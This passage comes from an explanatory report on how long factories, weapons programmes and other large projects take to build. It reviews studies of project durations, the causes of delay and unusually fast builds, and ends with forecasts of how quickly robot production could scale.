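Two years is close to VerWey's average for fabs, even though a fab is far more complicated than most plants. The two figures are measured differently, but their similarity suggests that a plant for a complicated product needn't be slow to build if somebody has already developed the machines.

The largest of these studies, *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025), covers more than 100,000 projects in India, including factories, canals, airports and offices. The 42,691 that were completed took a median of 2.5 years from announcement to completion and a mean of about 3.6. One in ten took ten years or more, and one in twenty took more than fifteen. Manufacturing was among the fastest sectors, and transport among the slowest.

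Those figures are also censored, because the data end in March 2022, when only 40% of the projects had been completed. About 5% had been abandoned, roughly 30% had an unknown outcome, and the rest were still under way. A project announced in 2018 could count as completed only if it took about four years or less, so the true median is probably longer than 2.5 years.

In India, bigger projects did take longer, but not in proportion to their size. A 1% higher cost went with a 0.18% longer build, so a project that cost ten times as much took about 50% longer:

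10^0.18 ≈ 1.5

Among projects in the same industry, the increase was about 40%. Delays can also raise costs, which may explain some of this increase.

Fernandes and Rigato found that build times depend partly on how soon owners want a project finished. From 2015, audits by India's central bank forced some banks to set aside more money against bad loans, which left them less to lend. Companies that relied more on those banks started fewer new projects but completed existing ones sooner. The researchers argue that expensive credit makes owners keener to get a nearly finished project earning money. A typical increase in reliance on those banks (one standard deviation) raised the rate of completion by only 6%, but the finding means that some recorded build times include slack.

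Most of these figures leave out some or all of the planning. *From Plans to Starts* (Brandsaas, Kurtzman and Nichols, 2025) measures planning time, using data on over 20,000 American manufacturing projects. By value, about 75% of those that reached construction had spent less than a year in planning, and almost none had spent more than three. These data also cover a short period. They begin in 2019, so a plan made in 2016 would look newer than it was, and one made in 2022 might still be waiting for construction to start.

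*Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects*, by Millar, Oliner and Sichel, used data from 1999 to 2010 and found longer planning times. American commercial buildings spent an average of 17 months in planning, or more than 28 months when the average gives expensive projects more weight. Factories may well be quicker to plan than shops and offices, but some of the difference probably comes from the shorter window.

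The next table compares the main figures. These figures use different start or end points, so a difference of a year or two between rows may mean very little.

| Class of project | Years | Spread | Clock | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons, reached IOC | Mean 11.0 | Not given | Programme start to IOC | GAO |
| US weapons, planned IOC date | Mean 12.4 (forecast) | Not given | Programme start to planned IOC | GAO |
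| US weapons, IOC since the late 1980s | Median about 8 | Longer for the costliest | Usually start of development to IOC | Tate |
| US weapons, upgrades and variants, since the early 1960s | Median 6.6, mean 6.9 | Slowest of each type over twice that type's median | Start of development or production to IOC | Dwyer |
| US ships and aircraft before 1961 | Mean about 5 | Not given | Concept to first fielding | Hudson Institute |
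| Hydroelectric dams | Median 7, mean 8.3 | From 29% early to 402% late | Decision to build to operation | Flyvbjerg and Budzier |
| Civil and defence projects of 23 types | Means from 1 to 14 | Varies by type | Final investment decision to going live | Flyvbjerg and colleagues |
| Indian construction projects, completed | Median 2.5, mean 3.6 | One in ten took 10 or more | Announcement to completion | Fernandes and Rigato |
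| New plants of listed companies | Mean about 2 | Similar in most industries | Announcement to end of construction | Koeva Brooks |
| New fabs worldwide | Mean 1.9 | Regional means from 1.6 to 2.1 | Start of construction to production | VerWey |
| US factories, planning only | Under 1 for about 75% by value | Almost none over 3 | Start of planning to start of construction | Brandsaas and colleagues |

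## Studies of what makes projects long

These averages don't explain why projects take so long. Researchers look for causes by comparing many programmes to see what the slow ones have in common. Most of these studies cover American weapons, because the Pentagon has reported their schedules in a fairly standard form since the 1960s.

In *Prolonged cycle times and schedule growth in defense acquisition*, a report from the research institute RAND, Riposo, McKernan and Duran (2014) reviewed studies going back to the 1960s and found three main reasons for delay: technical risk is hard to manage, programmes can't live up to their initial assumptions, and funding is unstable. They didn't check whether the studies were right, so their list mostly shows what specialists believe.

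### Predicting a programme's length

Jimenez (2016), in *Predicting Schedule Duration for Defense Acquisition Programs*, tried to predict the time from programme start to IOC using only facts known at the start. He wrote it as a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, a military graduate school. Out of 330 programmes in his database, 56 had the dates and funding records he needed. He tested 26 factors and kept four:

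- whether the programme modified an existing system
- whether it started in 1985 or later
- how much research and development money it had received before the start
- what share of its total research and development money that was

Together these four factors explained 43% of the variation in length, or 38% after a standard correction for the number of factors in the model. That correction doesn't account for the 22 factors he dropped. With 26 candidate factors and only 56 programmes, one or two could easily look important by chance.

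The strongest predictor of a programme's length was the share of money spent early. Jimenez suggests that spending more on reducing technical risk before the formal start may shorten the programme afterwards. But some of the reduction may arise because work done before the formal start doesn't count towards a programme's recorded length.

Dwyer compared groups of programmes in her larger set of more than 200. The p-values in the table give the chance of seeing differences at least this large if the groups were really alike.

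| Programmes compared | Time from start to IOC | Growth over the first schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Started under weaker central oversight, against stronger | 15.6 months longer (p < 0.01) | 15.6 points more (p = 0.07) |
| Started while defence budgets were rising, against falling | 9.6 months longer (p = 0.12) | 10.7 points more (p = 0.07) |
| Satellites, against everything else | Longer (p = 0.04) | More (p = 0.07) |
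| Started at the production decision, against the start of development | Shorter (p < 0.01) | No clear difference (p = 0.21) |

She also tested Tate's finding that optimistic schedules slip more. Her fitted equation amounts to:

actual time ÷ forecast time ≈ 1.25 × (1 + optimism)^0.12

The equation predicts 25% schedule growth for a programme with no optimism in its forecast. For a forecast that is 10% too optimistic, Dwyer reports expected growth of about 26%. The optimism adds only about one and a half percentage points, and it explains about 3% of the variation between programmes. This effect is far weaker than the one Tate found, though Dwyer considers the two results consistent.

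A measure of how hard the engineering is does much better. Tate describes work by Gene Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, who scored space probes for complexity on a scale from 0 to 1, using details such as their propulsion and instruments. Development time roughly followed this curve:

months ≈ 20 × e^(1.72 × complexity)

A simple probe scoring 0.2 would take about 28 months, and a complicated one scoring 0.8 about 80. The curve explained 72% of the variation. Nearly all the NASA missions that failed completely or partly had taken less time to develop than the curve predicted. A manager can evidently develop a mission faster than is usual for its complexity, but doing so seems to make failure more likely.

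Project plans may not allow for technical difficulty. In *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules*, Drezner and Smith (1990) studied ten programmes in detail and separated the length of the original plan from the later slippage. They found no sign that technical difficulty made the plans longer, but it did make programmes slip. With only ten cases, they could not estimate how much slippage it caused.

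### Immature technology

Engineers rate a technology's maturity by technology readiness level (TRL), from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in real use. GAO generally counts a technology as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. When a new part fails, work on everything designed around it may have to stop or be redone, as happened with the *Ford*'s arresting gear.

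The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition is a fast track meant to produce a prototype or field a system within five years. According to GAO, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. Seven of eight programmes now on the track still have technologies that need more development.

The Air Force's F-15EX fighter had mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. It is also a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so mature technology alone doesn't explain its speed. GAO's count shows how common immature technology is on the fast track, but measuring its effect would require comparing how long those 18 programmes took with how long the other 22 took.

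Dwyer's comparison of programmes by starting point has a similar problem, because many programmes that start at the production decision are upgrades. The strongest evidence that immature technology causes delay comes from histories of individual programmes, where auditors can trace a failed part's effects on the schedule.

GAO wants the Pentagon to develop immature technologies separately, before a programme depends on them. This might not shorten the total time from idea to use. But a small laboratory team, rather than an entire programme, would wait to find out whether a technology works, and officials could drop a bad idea cheaply.

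### Requirements and design changes

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) attributes many delays to the Pentagon's habit of fixing a programme's cost, schedule and performance at the start. It reports that leading companies reconsider all three at least every six months. These companies first aim for a product with the minimum functions that customers would value, then add others in later versions once the technology is ready.

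The Army's augmented-reality headset for soldiers shows what can happen otherwise. Its makers produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, but these didn't meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage. After eight years and three attempts, the Army is starting a new programme.

GAO found that 24 of the 30 major programmes that had not reached initial operational capability in its previous annual review had postponed it since their first full estimate. All of this is consistent with GAO's explanation but doesn't test it, because the companies mostly make different products and GAO has no matched group of weapons that started with flexible requirements.

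In 2011 GAO reported that schedule delays were three to five times as large in programmes whose performance requirements had changed as in those whose requirements had not. It warned that the delays could have led to the changes, because a programme in trouble may cut its requirements to limit the damage. The effect on the schedule also depends on the change. Dropping a sensor that doesn't work may save years, while adding one after engineers have finished the wiring may delay the programme by years.

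Tate found that programmes with more listed requirements took longer when defence budgets were growing, but not when budgets were shrinking. He suggests that programmes may shed requirements when money is short.

Starting construction before the design is finished causes changes that are easier to avoid. The Navy did this with the Constellation frigates, ordering six for more than $3.4 billion before the design was complete.

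### Uneven funding

Dwyer compared the research budgets programmes had expected with what they received, and found no significant link between the differences and schedule growth. Managers often blame delays on budget cuts, and a programme that needs $500 million for this year's work but receives $400 million does have to postpone something.

This was a weak test, because she had budget records for only some of the programmes, and in her main measure a cut in one year could cancel out an increase in another. She also tried the largest cut in any single year and again found no link. Funding may still matter a lot for particular programmes.

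Money can also affect the schedule before work begins. For a 1998 dissertation, McNutt surveyed government offices and contractors and received 317 replies. He concluded that expected funding largely determined the first schedule, and that contractors then offered whatever dates the government wanted. According to GAO, the Pentagon must secure money years ahead, which encourages officials to sign large contracts early so that the funds don't go to another programme.

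Giving one programme more money may slow down others. Etemadi (2020) notes in *Buying for the Right Battle* that the Pentagon's rapid acquisition offices typically deliver interim solutions within two years, but that they compete with existing programmes for resources, so some existing programmes deliver later and in smaller quantities. A rushed project is therefore poor evidence of how fast a whole industry could build if every project were rushed.

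### Suppliers and skilled workers

For another thesis, in 1995, Cashman sorted 549 schedule problems by cause, using contractors' monthly reports on 22 Air Force development programmes. Late subcontractors delayed 17 of the programmes and caused more working days of delay than anything else, including manufacturing and technical problems. But the contractors wrote these reports themselves and had an obvious reason to blame their suppliers.

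Cashman's categories also don't show how many of the late suppliers were the only possible source. The best evidence on single suppliers comes from cases such as Newport News's crowded dock and ASML's limited output of lithography machines. A second supplier can help only if it already has the equipment and has passed the customer's tests, which can take years for a complicated part.

Evidence on skilled labour is mostly of the same kind. Shortages delayed TSMC's first Arizona fab and several destroyers, but Dwyer lists the workforce, the health of the industrial base and regulation among the influences she didn't measure. Most programmes in GAO's 2026 assessment reported problems with their acquisition workforce, the officials who manage contracts, and most had not replaced staff who left. GAO doesn't estimate how many months of delay their absence causes.

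### Reviews, permits and testing

Dwyer cites an earlier GAO study of 24 programmes in which staff took an average of two years to complete the steps for a single milestone review, and 5,600 staff days to document them. Yet in her own data, programmes that started under stronger central oversight reached initial operational capability (IOC) more than a year sooner.

Dwyer offers two explanations. Engineering may determine how long a programme takes, with the paperwork done at the same time, and central officials may stop the armed services from promoting unrealistic plans. Both are plausible, but part of the gap could come from the data. The latest period of strong oversight began in 2009, so she had to use forecasts for many of its slower programmes, and the weapons produced also differed from period to period.

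Permits matter less for weapons than for plants, and the weapon studies don't measure them. How long a permit delays a project depends on what else the builder can do while waiting for it.

The Pentagon's test office reviewed 115 troubled programmes and argued that testing rarely causes delays. In a briefing reported by Inside Defense, it blamed the faults that testers discover in the weapons. The office had an interest in this conclusion, since it expected a fight in Congress over its independence. The argument is still largely right, because skipping a test doesn't repair the fault. But tests take time even when nothing fails, and a late simulator held up the F-35's trials for years.

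### Paying to finish sooner

In 1962 the economists Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer described a trade-off between the time and the cost of developing a weapon. A manager can save time by overlapping steps, pursuing several designs at once or adding people. Each further month saved costs more than the last, because overlapping steps leads to rework, most of the rival designs are discarded, and each extra person contributes less than the one before.

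In 1978, Lawrence Putnam published an equation for software projects that suggests how steep the curve could be. For a program of a given size, effort is proportional to 1 ÷ time⁴. The table shows the results for a project that would normally take 20 months.

| Months allowed | Total effort | Extra effort for the last month saved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | – |
| 19 | 123% | 23 points |
| 18 | 152% | 30 points |
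| 17 | 192% | 39 points |
| 16 | 244% | 53 points |

Putnam's equation implies that doubling the effort shortens a project by only 16%, and that finishing in three-quarters of the normal time more than triples the effort. Other models predict smaller increases. COCOMO II, the tool Tate used for his software estimates, adds 43% to the effort for the same reduction in time. But COCOMO II has no setting for anything faster, and Tate also describes a sharp limit beyond which projects generally fail.

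Adding people can even cost time. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding staff to a late software project makes it later, which people now call Brooks's law. Experienced programmers have to stop work to train the newcomers, and someone has to divide the tasks again. The number of pairs of people who may need to coordinate also grows quickly:

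pairs = *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who may need to communicate, and a team of 20 has 190. Brooks's law describes late projects with tightly connected tasks, and it doesn't apply to every kind of work. For example, a second crew can lay the other half of a road without talking much to the first. AI agents might need less training than new employees, because each copy could start with the same knowledge, but they would still have to make their separate pieces of work fit together.

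### A worked example

Physical projects have a further limit, because many of their tasks take the same time regardless of the number of workers. Suppose a company is building a small plant around one large machine, which it orders on the first day. Suppose also that doubling the number of workers halves the time every building job takes, which is a generous assumption.

| Task | Can start after | Weeks with 20 workers | Weeks with 40 workers |
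|---|---|---|---|
| Pour the foundation | Start | 10 | 5 |
| Let the concrete cure | Foundation | 4 | 4 |
| Put up the building | Curing | 16 | 8 |
| Wait for the machine | Start | 26 | 26 |
| Install the machine | Building and delivery | 8 | 4 |
| Run tests | Installation | 10 | 10 |
| Get official approval | Tests | 4 | 4 |

With 20 workers, the building is ready after 30 weeks and the machine is already there. Installation, tests and approval bring the total to 30 + 8 + 10 + 4 = 52 weeks.

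With 40 workers, the building is ready after 17 weeks, but the machine doesn't arrive until week 26. The total is 26 + 4 + 10 + 4 = 44 weeks. Doubling the workforce saves eight weeks, or 15%.

If the supplier had the machine in stock, 40 workers could finish in 35 weeks. Even if the workers did their own jobs instantly, curing, tests and approval would take 18 weeks. To finish sooner, the company would have to change those steps, for instance by using faster-setting concrete.

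### Three kinds of delay

Those last 18 weeks contain different kinds of waiting, and different things would shorten them.

| Kind of delay | What has to happen | Examples | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Something has to move, change or run | Curing, transport, hours of test running | A faster process, or more equipment side by side |
| Informational | Someone has to find out what works | Failed tests, design errors, wrong requirements | Better models, or more experiments at once |
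| Institutional | An organisation has to decide, pay or agree | Budgets, permits, contract talks, lawsuits | Different rules, or higher priority |

A single task can involve more than one kind. If the machine must run for 1,000 hours to show whether its bearings wear out, that takes about six of the ten weeks of testing, however clever the engineers are. If they spend the other four weeks finding out why a valve sticks, better software might cut that to days. A computer model of the bearings could also replace some of the 1,000 hours, once engineers had checked it against real tests.

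Jimenez and Dwyer can't separate these kinds of delay, because their data consist mainly of start dates, end dates and a few features of each programme. Cashman and the Pentagon's test office came closer by collecting the reasons for individual delays, though both relied on people's judgement of what caused each one. An audit of a single programme at a particular time, such as GAO's 2005 review of the F-35, can show which tasks were holding up others, but only for that programme.

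Most of the comparisons also show correlation rather than cause. Officials choose immature technology for their most ambitious weapons, which tend to have long lists of requirements, large budgets and many suppliers as well. Any of these could lengthen the schedule, and a sample of 56 or even 200 programmes is too small to separate all their effects.

A better test would use a change that affects some projects and not others for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. Fernandes and Rigato came close by using bank audits in India, because the central bank didn't choose which banks to audit based on how hard their customers' factories were to build. Their study isolates one institutional cause, the cost of credit. Nobody has done the same for immature technology, since no defence ministry would assign it to weapons at random.

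## Projects that were unusually fast

Natural experiments like the Indian bank audits are rare, but a project that finished unusually fast without a particular delay can at least show that the delay isn't necessary for every project of the same kind. For example, a single car factory that opens within a year disproves the claim that car factories have to take two years.

The table lists five projects that people have cited for their speed.

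| Project | Clock starts | Clock stops | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escort carrier *Casablanca* | Keel laid, November 1942 | Commissioning, July 1943 | 8 |
| P-80 jet fighter, prototype | Start of design, 1943 | Prototype complete, 1943 | 5 |
| Tesla car factory, Shanghai | Start of construction, January 2019 | First cars for employees, December 2019 | 12 |
| Ford truck plant, Louisville | End of production of the old models, late 2025 | First trucks for customers, later in 2027 (planned) | About 18–24 |
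| Anduril drone factory, Ohio | Announcement, January 2025 | First finished drone, July 2026 | 18 |

All five builders started with something not included in the measured time, such as a finished design or an existing building, and some accepted lower performance or took large risks.

### The selection problem

People remember these projects because they were fast. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, keeps a popular list of ambitious things that people did quickly. Lists like this leave out ordinary projects and failures, so they can't show how often attempts to work quickly succeed.

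A few very short build times would turn up even if no builder had a better method than the rest. Suppose that 1,000 factories have a median build time of 24 months, and that luck alone makes about two-thirds of them take between 15 and 40 months. One common way to describe such a spread is:

months = 24 × e^(0.5 × *z*)

Here *z* is a random number from a standard bell curve. It falls below −2.33 in 1% of cases, so about ten of the 1,000 factories would take less than 7.5 months. Someone who studied only those ten might conclude that any competent builder could finish in seven months.

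Studies of what fast projects have in common face the same problem. Many of these projects had a small team and a manager with unusual authority. That may help, or it may only make the results more variable, because a powerful manager can also commit everyone to a bad design. Finding out which is true requires data on failed projects too. In Bearden's data on space probes, which included failures, unusually fast development was associated with failure.

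Wartime production partly avoids this problem, because governments sped up whole industries rather than a few favoured projects.

### Wartime aircraft carriers

The US Maritime Commission awarded the contract for the *Casablanca* on 18 June 1942, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Casablanca (CVE-55)*. The industrialist Henry Kaiser's yard in Vancouver, Washington, laid the keel that November. The Navy commissioned the ship on 15 July 1943, just over eight months after the keel was laid and almost 13 months after the contract was awarded.

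The yard launched the last of 50 such ships on 8 June 1944, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history. That is an average of one launch every nine days for 14 months. If every ship had taken as long as the *Casablanca*, the yard would have had nearly 30 under construction at once, though the later ones were probably built faster.

Kaiser's yards were already building Liberty cargo ships in under 60 days each. Smithsonian magazine's *All Guts, No Glory for the Escort Carriers* describes how he assembled the carriers from prefabricated sections in the same way. The Navy first rejected the carrier design because the ship would be slow and carry only a third as many aircraft as a typical fleet carrier, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Built an Astounding 50 Casablanca-Class 'Escort' Aircraft Carriers*. Kaiser appealed to President Franklin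 Roosevelt, who approved it.

The Navy's objections were accurate. The *Casablanca* carried 27 aircraft, had thin bulkheads, and had a top speed of 19 knots, about half that of the Essex-class fleet carriers. In November 1943 a torpedo set off the bombs in a magazine of the second ship of the class, the *Liscome Bay*, which sank in 23 minutes, killing 644 men. A slower yard using the same drawings might well have built an equally vulnerable ship. The Navy accepted a less protected design in order to get many more carriers soon.

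The *Essex* itself is a closer comparison for the *Gerald R. Ford*, since Newport News built both and each was the lead ship of a class of fleet carriers. The yard laid the keel of the *Essex* in April 1941, and the Navy commissioned it 20 months later, in December 1942. The *Ford* took 7.7 years by the same measure. So a new class of warship doesn't have to take many years to build, at least when the yard gets priority for workers and steel. But the *Essex* had no reactors, electromagnetic catapults or software, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the *Ford*'s extra time those account for.

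### Wartime aircraft, tanks and rubber

Carriers are a small part of wartime production. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, compared the growth of output before and after several sudden surges in demand. An annual multiplier of 2 means that output doubles in a year. The last two columns follow from their multipliers, using:

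doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(annual multiplier)

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After ÷ before | Doubling time after (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 |
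| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks multiplied growth rates by 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases". That range leaves out the smallest acceleration of the six cases, 1.2 for drones, and the largest, almost 4.7 for rubber.

The ratio also depends on how fast production was growing before the shock. American tank production was already growing 2.57-fold a year, presumably because rearmament had begun, so its ratio looks modest even though output then doubled every six months. The drone figure is harder to explain, because Denain and Rivière also report that production of these drones, which a pilot steers by video, grew from artisan workshops to more than 2 million a year. A doubling time of 30 months seems far too slow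 for that. It is a worldwide figure, so it may understate growth in Ukraine.

Tank and aircraft production grew so quickly partly because manufacturers could convert existing car plants to military work, which left civilians without new cars. An economy can do this only once, and only if it has suitable plants to convert.

Synthetic rubber needed new factories. Chemists already knew how to make it, and the American government supplied huge amounts of capital, but the industry still took four years to grow from almost nothing. Output that grows 4.65-fold a year rises about a hundredfold in three years, but even that may be only just enough if the starting amount is tiny. An AI system expanding a very small industry could face the same wait, even with unlimited money and government backing.

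### The P-80 prototype

In 1943 Skunk Works, a small development group at Lockheed, designed and built the prototype of the P-80, an early American jet fighter, in about five months. At its peak the group had 23 designers and 105 people making parts. Accounts of fast engineering often mention this project.

The prototype used an existing British jet engine. Lockheed enlarged the aircraft for the service version to fit a more powerful American engine, and the first ones reached the Army Air Forces in 1945. It therefore took most of two years to go from the start of design to a combat-ready aircraft, which is still extremely fast but about four times as long as the prototype took.

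The P-80 also became outdated quickly. The Air Force introduced its successor, the F-86, in 1949, although trainers based on the P-80 flew for decades. A modern fighter has to stay useful for much longer, and it needs the sensors and software that took up so much of the F-35's schedule. The P-80 shows that a small group can design and build a flying airframe in months, given an engine, but it is weak evidence of how quickly anyone could test and correct a system like the F-35.

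### Tesla's factory in Shanghai

Tesla's first factory in China is probably the most cited example of a plant built quickly in recent years. Sources give different times for it, mainly because they use different end points. All the figures in the table count from the start of construction, which was on 7 January 2019 according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai*.

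| Clock stops | Months |
|---|---|
| Apparent pilot production | Just over 7 |
| Trial production, as Denain and Rivière count it | 8 |
| Plant "production ready", as Tesla counts it | 10 |
| First cars for employees | Almost 12 |
| First cars for the public | 12 |

The seven-month figure comes from InsideEVs' *Let's Take A Closer Look At Tesla's Incredible Progress In China*, which adds that nobody outside the company knew how much of the displayed car Tesla had made locally. The first cars came 17 months after Tesla signed the project agreement in July 2018.

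Fortune's *How Elon Musk Built a Tesla Factory in China* (2020) reports that when deliveries began, the plant was assembling just over 1,000 cars a week, a third of the rate Tesla wanted from the first phase. Only about 30% of the parts came from local suppliers, so the plant relied on factories elsewhere for the rest.

Tesla didn't need to develop a car either. It was already making the Model 3 in California, after months of production trouble that nearly bankrupted it. The Chinese authorities provided quick approvals and preferential loans, and issued the site's certificate of acceptance in three days.

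Tesla built this plant quickly, yet reported in its *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) that it took about 65% less investment per unit of capacity than the company's American Model 3 line. Peck and Scherer's trade-off between time and cost applies to a single project at a given level of knowledge. Tesla's second attempt could be both faster and cheaper because its engineers had learned from the first, though lower Chinese construction costs probably helped too.

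#### The same company in Germany

Tesla's factory near Berlin took almost twice as long, about 22 months from the start of construction in May 2020 to the opening, according to the German broadcaster DW. Tesla started building with only preliminary permits, at the risk that the authorities would refuse the final one.

Clean Energy Wire reports that Tesla had planned to open its German factory in July 2021, 14 months after construction began, but construction ran late and approvals were outstanding. The final permit came on 4 March 2022. Tesla had therefore expected to build almost as fast in Germany as in China, and most of the difference came from delays. Musk blamed German bureaucracy, but permits can't explain the whole delay because construction was also late. This comparison is more informative than most because both factories had the same owner, who was equally impatient in each case.

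The speed of Tesla's first Shanghai plant seems to have been repeatable. Tesla's second plant there, which makes large batteries, took nine months from groundbreaking in May 2024 to operation, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025). Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, or 6 to 9 at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. By that measure, the first Shanghai plant was exceptional for a Western company but fairly normal for China.

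### Ford's conversion in Louisville

Converting an existing plant should save time. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers in the United States can re-equip a car plant for a new product in 6 to 10 months. As an example, they say Ford converted its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

Ford's own dates don't support that. Newcomb (2026) writes in *Ford Fathom on Track*, an article for Ford's website, that the plant shut down in late 2025 and that crews had stripped it to a bare shell by February 2026. Ford plans to build prototypes of its new electric truck, the Fathom, there in the first quarter of 2027, more than a year after the shutdown, and to supply customers later in 2027.

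The shorter figure may have spread because companies announce progress early. Kothari notes in a correction to *Ford Converts Louisville Plant For The $28,000 Fathom Electric Truck* that in August 2026 Ford told the press it had finished the conversion in under a year, then added that work was continuing. Lee (2026) reports in *Ford Built 5,000 Fathom Castings, But None Will Reach Customers* that by late October Ford had made more than 5,000 of the truck's large aluminium castings, all for prototypes.

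Ford already had a building of 3 million square feet and an experienced workforce, but it replaced almost everything else. Crews removed 25,000 tons of equipment and poured new concrete. Ford is also introducing a new truck and a new way to assemble it, in which workers complete the front, the rear and the battery section separately before joining them. The conversion costs $2 billion, and the plant loses more than a year of production.

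Tesla started in Shanghai with a proven car but no building, and it was still faster than Ford, which had a building but an unproven car. This suggests that a proven product may matter more than an existing building, though two plants in different countries are too few to be sure. The fab records are consistent with this, since equipping and qualifying a fab can take longer than constructing the building.

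### Anduril's factory in Ohio

Anduril, an American weapons company founded in 2017, announced a factory near Columbus, Ohio, in January 2025 and promised production by July 2026. It started making its Fury combat drone there in March 2026, ahead of schedule, which few weapon projects manage. It showed off the first finished drone on 27 July (Donaldson 2026, *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone*).

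Anduril saved time by moving into a developer's building. Breaking Defense's *Anduril picks Columbus for new ‘Arsenal’ factory* (2025) reported that the company would take over an existing structure. The developer said in a statement carried by Bisnow that it would complete the first building, of 775,000 square feet, in 2025. The state's development agency also offered $310 million in grants over ten years.

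The aircraft existed too. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril advances Arsenal-1 project in Ohio* reports Anduril's claim that it took the Fury from a blank sheet to a complete aircraft in 365 days. Flight tests began in October 2025. Anduril designed the Fury to be easy to make. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026) reports that 94% of its components are commercially available and that its engine comes from a business jet. About 30 workers learned to build it in California before starting work in Ohio.

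Anduril's production line at Arsenal-1 has almost no robots. John Malone, who runs it, previously worked at Tesla and told reporters that excessive automation had threatened the effort to increase Model 3 production, according to Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1*. He prefers to have people build the first aircraft, then automate the steps where it would help. More capable robots might change that advice, but for now manual work is part of the reason Arsenal-1 is one of the fastest new weapon factories in the United States.

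The line has 22 stations. On a single shift, each aircraft moves to the next station every five working days, so the line finishes about 50 a year. Anduril says three shifts could make 150, which is still a modest number. The company started production before it had won a production contract and while the Air Force was still testing the aircraft, the same kind of concurrency as on the F-35. A fault should be much easier to correct in a small drone than in an F-35, but Anduril may still have to modify the ones it has built.

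The 18 months also cover only the first production line. J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026) puts the workforce at more than 300 as of October. Anduril plans to employ 4,000 people there and expects hiring to take about a decade.

### How fast robot production could grow

Denain and Rivière use the wartime multipliers and factory build times to estimate how quickly the world could expand robot production if robots could do most manual work. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months. They don't expect that pace to last, because output started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

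In their main scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027. By then manufacturers are making 200,000 humanoids a year, and output is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Three years of growth at 1.4 to 2.2 times that rate would give:

200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million a year

200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)³ ≈ 33 million a year

This is close to the 10 to 30 million that Denain and Rivière report for the end of 2030. The difference between 1.4 and 2.2 compounds to an almost fourfold difference in output after three years, so the result depends heavily on which wartime cases are used.

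#### Factories and gearboxes

They then check whether factories and parts would allow such growth. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take around 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000 people. The world economy looks able to supply this much space and labor.

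The estimate of floor space is optimistic, though. It is based on a factory where the American company Agility makes at most about 500 humanoids a year but aims to make 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60% of that target. At the factory's present output per square foot, the world would need at least 12 times as much space, although output may be low only because the factory lacks customers.

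Parts are a tighter limit, especially precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The humanoid design in the study uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

The supply of a second type, cycloidal reducers, gives the same ceiling of about 30 times the 2025 output of humanoids, assuming robot makers get every reducer in the world. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers or more.

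Suppliers can expand because reducers don't need cleanrooms, and Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Without a surge, they expect at least a fourfold increase.

Combining the limits gives lower figures than the wartime multipliers alone. The table shows annual production rates at the end of 2030.

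| Robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The figure for humanoids is lower partly because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years for rapid growth. Drones depend less on purpose-built factories, so their makers could respond sooner.

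Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether wartime is an optimistic or a pessimistic guide. Robots that could replace much of human labour might attract more money than any war has, but a wartime government can order companies to stop making other things. No historical case combines that much investment with that kind of government power.

The forecast assumes that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. It leaves out superintelligent AI and mostly leaves out robots building more robots, a process that growth models try to capture. Denain and Rivière expect such robots to shorten these timelines only after the first few waves of production, because a few hundred thousand humanoids could do little of the world's construction and factory work.

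## What AI has changed so far in design, building and testing

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots the world's factories could make. How far robots and AI software can shorten other projects is a separate question, and most useful measurements of it are only a few months old.

The best test of whether AI shortens projects would be to compare how long similar projects take with and without it. Researchers have mostly measured easier things, such as how many programmes use a tool or how often a robot completes a task. Both numbers can rise without a project finishing sooner, if the tool or robot speeds up work that isn't on the critical path.

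### Research

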